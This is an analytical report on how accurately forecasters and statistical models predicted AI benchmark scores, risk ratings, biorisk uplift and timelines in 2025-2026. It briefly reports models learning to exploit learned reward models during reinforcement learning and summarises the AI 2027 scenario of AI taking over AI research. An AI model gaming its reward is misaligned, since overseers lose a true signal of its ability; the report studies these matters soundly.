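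The 421 respondents came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey therefore measures how well people who already expected fast progress could predict it.

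OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after.

The announcement changed forecasts most for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The previous best score was 2%, and OpenAI reported about 24% for o3. According to Binksmith and colleagues, this was already higher than the early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, a year later. Epoch AI reports that the early median was about 30 percentage points below the final result of 40.7% and the later respondents' median was about 10 points above it, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. In log-odds, the early group was 1.7 units too low and the later group 0.4 too high.

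The median for all respondents was 40%, almost exactly right. But this was partly luck, because the median combined forecasts from one group that were far too low with forecasts from a larger group that were somewhat too high. If OpenAI had announced o3 after the survey closed, the median would probably have been far off.

The early respondents could have known about reasoning training, since o1-preview had been public for eleven weeks. But in a preliminary run of FrontierMath, o1-preview scored only 1%, the same as GPT-4o and less than two other models, none of which had reasoning training. The one hint that reasoning training would help came from a small trial in which models had five tries at each of four problems, and o1-preview solved them more reliably than the others. A forecaster would have had to trust that trial over the main scores to expect the gains that followed.

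The final rankings suggest that the extra information helped. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall and eighth among those who answered before o3, so seven of the top 40 forecasters came from this early group. That means 5% of the early group reached the top 40, compared with 12% of the later group. People chose when to answer, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

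### Benchmark results at the end of 2025

| Benchmark | Best score shown to early respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

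Respondents correctly expected large gains on all five tests. The size of each error is less certain than it appears in the table. The RE-Bench result is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from partly different tests.

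SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which the median forecast was too high. Some respondents argued that its problems suited reasoning models and that developers worked hard to score well on it. Others thought scores were on the steep part of an S-shaped curve and would keep climbing quickly. But Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark, and together they had solved only 87% of its problems. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined.

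Respondents who answered later also saw OpenAI's reported score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, which made the model look stronger than it was under the survey's rules. Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because, by their account, o3 had five attempts per problem and the survey allowed only one.

FrontierMath had a similar problem. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own test, but the survey used Epoch AI's measurements for the final result, and their highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. A rise from 24% to 51% is about 1.2 units of log-odds. Adding the same rise to 18.7% gives 43%, close to the actual 40.7%. The later group's overestimate may therefore have come more from the starting score than from too much optimism about progress during 2025.

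An Epoch AI analyst's forecast was further off than the median forecast of later respondents. In May 2025 the analyst expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and now considers that forecast an overreaction to o3's sudden gain. The analyst had also relied on the benchmark's difficulty labels, which poorly predicted which problems models could solve. Models sometimes guessed an answer from an informal argument without working through the full mathematics.

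### Why forecasters missed on Cybench

Cybench is the benchmark in the survey closest to a dangerous capability, and the median forecast for it was 20 points too low. Binksmith and colleagues listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35% as the best score in the survey because they did not yet know about o1's 45%.

Log-odds give a rough idea of how much the outdated score mattered. Respondents' median forecast of 62% was 1.1 units above the 35% they saw. A rise of the same size from 45% would have given

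z = ln(0.45/0.55) + 1.1 ≈ 0.9

or about 71%. The old baseline could then explain about 9 of the 20 missing points. This assumes that respondents reasoned from the score in front of them, and many may not have.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI identifies two other likely causes of the error. Some respondents noted that the test was hard but did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. If that expectation affected their forecasts, part of the error came from wrongly predicting what companies would disclose, and the forecasters may have had a better idea of the models' ability than the 62% suggests.

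People also forecast the Cybench score on Metaculus, a website where they can revise their predictions over time. An early copy of its question list showed an estimate of 62.3% from three forecasters, close to the survey's median. The final estimate in Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* was 82.6%, from nine forecasters. These groups are too small to reveal much about forecasting skill, and the later forecasters may have seen most of the year's results. But the change shows how far a forecast can move if people keep revising it.

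### Predicting OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings during 2025.

| Risk category | Possible change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

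The autonomy and cyber ratings rose by the end of February, within six weeks of the survey's close. The low probability for biology was the clearest miss, though that depends on what the question was measuring. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the biology question unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its safety framework in April. They and Epoch AI later resolved it as yes.

That decision largely determines how accurate the forecasts look. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The three resolved medians average 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Without biology, the average is 0.14.

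Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with a biological weapon. Epoch AI thinks they were wrong and cites GPT-5.2's High rating. But OpenAI first applied that rating as a precaution, so the rating alone doesn't show that the respondents were wrong about the danger.

### A virology test and a laboratory

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how well people predict events, show how different these questions can be. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

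*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey that asked when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. The researchers then tested such teams and found that o3 had already matched the best one. They date the result to April 2025, within months of the survey. They think models had probably also reached a second level in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

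The virology forecast was off by more than five years, a much larger error than in any of the AI Digest medians. The question was also harder, because the researchers measured the human teams after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to estimate how well the virologists would do as well as how quickly models would improve. Most respondents specialised in biology or in forecasting world events, and perhaps few had followed the change in AI training closely.

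The error matters because the experts thought the test was relevant to real danger. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models could match the top virology team. They had expected models to reach that level in the 2030s, which would have left more time to prepare safeguards. In a related scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they estimated that protections built into models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

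In the institute's later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial while it was still running (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Forecasters | Median for internet only | Median for internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
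| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The overall forecast of 27% implied that about 21 participants with AI would finish the tasks, but only four did.

Virologists had the least accurate medians, mainly because they overestimated novices in general. Their two medians differ by 10 points, not much more than the superforecasters' 8. People who work in laboratories every day may underestimate how hard basic techniques are for beginners. The ranking of the groups is uncertain, since only 17 virologists took part and no difference between groups was statistically significant.

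The trial is stronger evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted benefit from AI. Its results are roughly compatible with a benefit of up to 6 percentage points. The superforecasters' predicted benefit of 8 points is just outside that range, and the 15-point gap between the medians for all forecasters is well outside it.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. This trend is almost flat and is based on only one measured result. It makes little allowance for a sudden rise in the success rate, which is possible when a task has many steps.

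### AI 2027 and its predictions for 2025

The AI Futures Project also published its own predictions in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. Its writers knew about o3, reasoning training and early agents, and they expected rapid gains from all three.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. It calculated the pace by comparing the actual change with the change it had predicted. For example, it had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. That was a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

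The overall figure depends on how the group combined the 15 predictions. Seven of them concerned computing power, which grew roughly as expected. When the group averaged all 15 equally, progress was 75% of the scenario's pace. The group preferred to average whole categories so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave between 58% and 66%. Both methods show slower progress than in the scenario, but someone who cares mostly about inputs would see a smaller error.

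The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error and showed a faster curve. A reader who planned around that graph would have expected long autonomous tasks too early.

Outside the benchmarks, the results were mixed. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. The writers graded most of their descriptions of AI agents as accurate, including the prediction that agents would be impressive but unreliable. But they were judging their own work, and descriptions like these are easier to grade generously than numbers.

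A forecaster can adjust a crossing date for the 65% figure by dividing the original wait by 0.65. The scenario's takeover of AI research begins 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and the period of rapid change would end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. The group thinks even these dates are too early because it expects growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, so it puts the same period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

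Within months, the group found that it had overcorrected in one area. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland wrote that coding agents had recently improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The safety research group Redwood Research describes similar surprises in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did much better than its writer had expected, and Opus 4.6 then far exceeded the writer's raised expectations.

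### The 2026 expert panel on time horizons

By 2026, forecasters had more than a year of results from reasoning models. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI researchers, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel to forecast the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. When the survey opened, the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

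On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median forecast and came close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' median forecast implies about 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months. That matches the average rate since 2019, over a period that includes the years before and after reasoning models arrived. One doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts had a recent score and could have known about this faster trend, but their median forecast fitted the older one.

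The experts' forecast for a longer horizon implied an even sharper slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two medians imply a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years after 2026. The experts didn't have to make their answers consistent, and some may have expected a limit on compute or a failure to measure long tasks. But even at the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in less than ten months.

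People who extrapolated the trend could also underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. The forecaster chose a median of 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration, but decided a month later that this was too low.

In an earlier round of the panel, in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that this version had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2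 solved five. The result shows that the median forecast was too low, but if GPT-5.2 had solved two fewer, its score would have been 20%.

### When forecasts were accurate

Forecasters working before reasoning models existed badly underestimated the results AI would achieve once they arrived. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems did so in July 2025. The same forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Larger pretrained models improve on such tests too, so a new training method can't explain every error.

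Knowing about the method was not enough to fix this. The early AI Digest respondents could have read about o1-preview, but they still failed to predict the later results on FrontierMath. Those who answered after o3 had more useful evidence, because the new method had already scored high on the test they were predicting. Such a score removes much of the uncertainty about an initial jump but helps little in predicting the growth rate afterwards. This may explain why people who had seen o3 overestimated some gains in 2025, and why well-informed forecasters underestimated others in 2026.

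Real-world effects were harder to predict than test scores. Some AI Digest respondents gave an 80% interval as well as a single number. If a group is well calibrated, 80% of its intervals should contain the result.

| Question | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
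| Cybench | 70% |
| AI company revenue | 58% |

About 81% of all the benchmark intervals contained the result, compared with 65% of those for revenue and public concern. Only about a third of the respondents gave intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

The errors on real-world questions went in both directions. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. As with Cybench, the survey had given them an outdated starting point, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even if they had predicted that revenue would triple from the newer figure, their forecast would have been only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the share was about 0.6%. Real effects therefore don't always arrive later than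 test scores suggest.

It is less clear which people forecast best. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters came closest to the result of the laboratory trial, yet in 2022 they had given the Olympiad result an even lower probability than the experts did. The studies are also hard to compare, because each asked different people about different things at a different time. The AI Digest survey comes closest to a fair test of how new information affects forecasts, because people answered the same questions before and after o3.

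## What was publicly known before September 2024

Forecasters who answered after OpenAI announced o3 could reason from a working example. Until OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, the public had only research papers, news reports and essays. To allow for reasoning models before then, a forecaster needed to know that some new method would let models make good use of much more inference compute, which method it would be, when it would work, and how much it would raise scores. The public sources gave good grounds for expecting such a method but much less evidence on the other three points.

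### Early evidence that thinking longer would help

One of the clearest early results came from a board game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a system that learns by playing against itself, to play a game called Hex. AlphaZero searches ahead before each move, so it can use more inference compute by examining more continuations. Jones found that a player with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. If C is training compute and S is search compute, players of equal strength lie along the line

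log₁₀ S ≈ constant − 1.2 log₁₀ C

Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. The project took only about 600 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards, so outsiders could afford this kind of research. A year later, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of Jones's results and accurately extrapolated it to larger amounts of search. But Hex has simple rules and a clear winner, so it was uncertain whether language models would benefit in the same way.

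In 2022 researchers showed that language models solve more problems when a prompt includes worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Davidson and colleagues noted that this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, typically helps larger models more. That was a reason to expect its value to grow.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared five ways to trade between training compute and inference compute. They noted that companies serving millions of users have a reason to keep each answer cheap, so those companies could run much more capable versions of the same models internally at a higher cost per answer. They suggested that evaluators use the more expensive techniques to anticipate which capabilities would later become widely available.

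In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues predicted that developers would keep finding cheap improvements to trained models and combining them, and observed that forecasters had paid little attention to such improvements. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a bolder version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), where he used the word "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* lists the changes he expected next, including giving a model more time or text to think before it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained to do this.

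Academic work was moving in the same direction. In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that a small language model that used its inference compute well could beat a model 14 times its size, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time. By that summer, several people had publicly described the kind of change that was coming.

### The method that researchers favoured

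OpenAI published a closely related experiment in May 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. Under "outcome supervision", the reward model learns from whether each solution's final answer is correct. Under "process supervision", it learns from people's judgements of each step. The researchers collected 800,000 of these judgements.

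They then had a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, and had each reward model choose one solution per problem. With process supervision, the chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time. Davidson and colleagues reported 72% for outcome supervision. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the OpenAI team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, and process supervision again did better.

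The solution-writing model stayed the same. Lightman and colleagues called training it with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" that they had deliberately left out. An attentive reader could have predicted that OpenAI would try this. But the results suggested that such training should reward good steps, and other researchers drew the same lesson. That November, *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) reported that current research generally favored process supervision, though it argued for a different approach to judging unfinished solutions.

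DeepSeek succeeded by rewarding final answers, the method that had done worse in the comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an initial version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct answers and for following a set format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but gave up because steps were hard to define and to judge automatically, and because it concluded that models would inevitably learn to exploit a reward model that judged them. It also abandoned tree search, the technique behind AlphaZero. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), one reason was that the model that guides the search was too hard to train.

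DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not prove these approaches can't work. R1 shows one method that was enough, but OpenAI may have used a different one for o1, since it has not published its full training method.

A 2022 experiment that Davidson and colleagues included in their survey had provided a better clue. Researchers trained a small model on a larger model's solutions to coding puzzles. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when nobody checked the solutions, and to 38.2% when a program had verified them. Simple automatic checks more than doubled the gain. But this was one of fourteen techniques the survey analysed, and nothing indicated that it was the most important.

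### How much warning there was of the date

The press gave the most specific warnings. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough. The system could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems, though Reuters could not verify this. In July 2024 Reuters described an OpenAI project called Strawberry, which used a special form of training after pretraining to improve reasoning. In late August The Information reported that OpenAI hoped to release Strawberry that autumn. A forecaster who followed the news therefore had ten months' notice that OpenAI was working on something related to mathematics, but only about two weeks' notice of when it was likely to be released.

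Aschenbrenner wrote that all the leading developers were "rumored" to be making large research bets to overcome a shortage of training text. These included reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. He thought developers would probably succeed, but saw a real chance that progress would stall and gave no date for any particular method.

The right experiment could also fail if researchers tried it too early. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and found no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. An academic group with a small budget could have run the same trial in 2023 and concluded that the idea didn't work.

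Model size was not the only factor, however. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model released in August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it predated o1-preview and so could not have learned from a reasoning model's answers. Outsiders therefore had a suitable model to experiment on before o1-preview came out, but only for a few weeks.

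### Estimates of the size

Villalobos and Atkinson had published a range of estimates more than a year earlier. The table converts these into months of progress, assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Training compute saved | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times | 20 months |
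| Tasks with a chain of reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | 40 months |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 60 to 80 months |

They had seen the largest savings only in programming and formal mathematics, where a program can test thousands of attempts and keep one that works. For most language tasks, their estimate matches the tenfold compute-equivalent gain that Epoch AI's researchers later calculated for reasoning training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, offers another check. To score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, one group of models needed about 14 times as many tokens as models with ten times their training compute. That ratio is within the range they estimated for most language tasks.

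The match is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster would still have had to choose between a saving of 20 months and one of more than six years. Villalobos and Atkinson also had no estimate for chain-of-thought reasoning, the technique closest to what followed, and they listed the effect of larger scale on it as unknown. When they extended Jones's experiment, the exchange rate varied even in Hex. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to cut training compute by a factor of ten, and close to perfect play the trade-off disappeared.

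Tests on the models of mid-2024 would have suggested a much smaller effect. DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o's score on AIME rose from 9.3% to only 13.4% when it answered each question 64 times and submitted the most common answer. The full o1 model scored 79.2%. Voting raised GPT-4o's log-odds of a correct answer by 0.4, while o1's log-odds were 3.6 higher than GPT-4o's with a single answer. Anyone who used voting to estimate the value of more inference compute would have missed nearly all of the later gain, because GPT-4o had not yet learned to use a long answer well.

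Aschenbrenner had no figure for the next step either. In the web edition of his essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he advised readers who kept being surprised by AI to count factors of ten in compute and efficiency, but he called unhobbling the hardest kind of improvement to quantify.

### Foresight or hindsight

Those who think the shift was foreseeable can point to consistent evidence: search had made game-playing systems stronger, written reasoning had improved language models, and OpenAI had named reinforcement learning as its next step. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that researchers had "long suspected" that reinforcement learning could be the key to much better reasoning in language models. Epoch AI was writing after the method had succeeded, but the papers from 2021 to 2024 partly support its claim.

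*Summary of Situational Awareness* recounts a large forecasting error from August 2021, when professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be 12.7% in June 2022. The actual score was 50%, a difference of 1.9 units in log-odds. Google's Minerva reached that score with extra training on scientific text and a vote among 64 answers. Forecasters had therefore already seen low-compute training and extra inference compute invalidate a prediction about mathematics whose answers a program can check.

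The objection is that anyone who starts from reasoning models and looks backwards will find papers that seem to predict them. A fair test has to include ideas that looked just as promising at the time. In 2023, process supervision had better experimental support than rewarding final answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that researchers are still finding ways to apply process supervision to agents, where it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Programs using tree search had beaten the world's best Go players, but Epoch AI says researchers had only modest success using it to improve reasoning in language models.

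Agents changed the trend, but later than many people hoped. Developers and hobbyists built programs such as AutoGPT around language models in 2023, and by spring 2024 better scaffolds had sharply raised scores on SWE-bench. Yet in April 2025 OpenAI's best models could not complete even its simpler simulated network attack without help. The summary of Aschenbrenner's expectations lists three changes without indicating which would come first: longer thinking, giving a model all the documents a new employee would read, and letting it use a computer as a person does. Longer thinking arrived within three months, while computer use improved greatly only during 2025.

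Other public arguments pointed towards a slowdown. Prominent researchers had predicted that deep learning would plateau, and Aschenbrenner took the shortage of training text seriously. The best scores on Epoch AI's index had barely risen in the year after GPT-4, which made a stall look plausible. Informed people still disagreed in August 2024, six weeks before the release, when Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that Aschenbrenner's timetable depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

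Most new techniques also turn out to matter little, as Gundlach and colleagues found for pretraining. If a forecaster had made a crossing date earlier for every promising paper, the forecast would soon have been far too early.

The objection is convincing about the method and the date, and mostly convincing about the size of the improvement. It is much weaker against the claim that some improvement of this kind was likely. In mid-2024, a careful forecaster could have justified a wider range of dates for crossing the threshold, with more weight on early ones, but not a specific new date.

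### What developers knew

OpenAI's researchers had information that outsiders could not get from published work. When the company announced o1-preview, it published charts showing that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam, rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. Before then, outsiders had a similar curve for the board game Hex, but not for a leading language model trained to reason. Staff who had seen such results during development could estimate both the size of the jump in performance and the gains from using more compute.

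Developers also knew which experiments had failed. DeepSeek found that some small models gained nothing, but did not publish this until its report on R1. Aschenbrenner had warned that developers no longer published their most important results, and he expected their approaches to diverge because of this. A trend based on released models would then be less useful for predicting any one developer's next release.

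This secrecy doesn't necessarily last long. DeepSeek published a working recipe four months after o1-preview. But four months can be a long time for someone trying to predict a dangerous capability, because at recent rates the time horizon can double in that period.

Outsiders still lack much of this information. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on the compute used after pretraining to establish how fast it is growing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem with the automation of AI research in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They expect outside estimates based on indirect signs to be far less reliable than developers' own records, and they recommend that developers track this automation with standard measures that they could share if necessary.

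### Signs that outsiders can watch

Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect indicators at once, including time horizons, scores on private tests, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. Test scores can reveal a break in the trend soon after it happens, but only after a developer has built and tested the new model.

Spending is a possible earlier sign. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments in which models practise tasks. But spending might not have given a warning in 2024, because the reinforcement learning stage of early reasoning models such as R1 was cheap. Spending is more likely to show that developers are expanding a method that already works.

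The record before September 2024 suggests three other signs to look for. A small experiment may show that a new input can replace training compute, as one did with the board game Hex. A technique may work better in larger models, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Or a developer may name an obvious next experiment and then publish little about it, as OpenAI did after May 2023. These signs would also have drawn attention to ideas that failed, so they are more useful for choosing which ideas to test than for predicting when one will work. An outsider could test an idea by repeating a small training run on each new generation of open models, since a method that fails on one generation may work on the next.

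The next shift could be to training on work that has no simple correct answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several ways to add learned judgements to a check of the final answer. In Math-Shepherd, for example, a model continues a partial solution many times, and the latest step's score is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If three of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.375. People don't have to judge each step, but someone still has to supply the answer. More general reward models learn preferences across many tasks and could, in principle, guide training on research plans or laboratory advice.

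The main obstacle is that models can learn to exploit learned rewards. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used learned preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead to this problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that learned judges of individual steps have the same weakness, and proposes checking steps with a program instead. These methods are already in use, but that is not evidence of a new trend. If one of them became reliable at scale, the largest effects might appear in biology and open-ended research, where reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems to have helped less than in hacking competitions.

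Another candidate for the next shift is training many models to work together. In 2025 Epoch AI suggested looking for such shifts by asking how people increase their own mental resources. Organisations hire more staff, so it predicted that developers would train models to collaborate in parallel, which would give them another way to use inference compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. But this growth doesn't show that training agents together makes them more capable. It would be stronger evidence if a jointly trained group beat the same number of separately trained models using the same total compute.

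## Forecasts by statistical models, checked against results

A statistical forecast uses none of these warning signs. It reflects a new training method only if its data already include models trained that way. Several such forecasts can now be compared with results. Some relied mainly on models from before reasoning training, and others predicted that the faster progress since its introduction would soon end.

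### From release date to rating to score

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three of the tests that AI Digest's respondents had just been predicting. They used two equations:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Here x is a model's release date, z is a general rating of its ability and y is its score on a benchmark. The rating is an Elo score, like those of chess players. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The first equation is a straight line through the ratings of the leading models. The second is an S-curve through the scores of all the models tested.

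Combining the two equations gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = ecx + (ed + f)

so the method assumes that the log-odds of a leading model's score rise at a constant rate. A new training method can break either step. It could make ratings rise faster, or it could improve skill at hacking or programming by more than the ratings suggest. A model that hacks far better than its predecessor but is no more pleasant to talk to would beat the forecast even if ratings stayed on trend.

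Pimpale and colleagues chose this method after backtesting six. Each used either training compute or release date as its input. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted the Elo rating or the "first principal component", the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The researchers sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the top scores in the next group. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) in percentage points.

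| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The forecasters used Elo, the second-best option, because almost every leading model has a rating. They used release dates because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. Dates also had an advantage when the training method changed. The compute figures covered only pretraining, so a forecast based on them would have missed the effect of extra reinforcement learning. A forecast based on dates includes progress from every cause, but assumes that progress continues at its average past pace.

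The backtest was a weak check on long forecasts because some of its test periods lasted only two months. The researchers also warned that they had fitted almost all their predictions to models from the pretraining era. They wrote that progress could be faster than they forecast if o1 marked the start of a new paradigm.

### The forecasts for January 2026

For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts. The lower one used their own runs of 17 models in a simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The higher one added the best results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench they had only METR's scores for eight models, so they made a single forecast.

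| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best public scaffolds | Best result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

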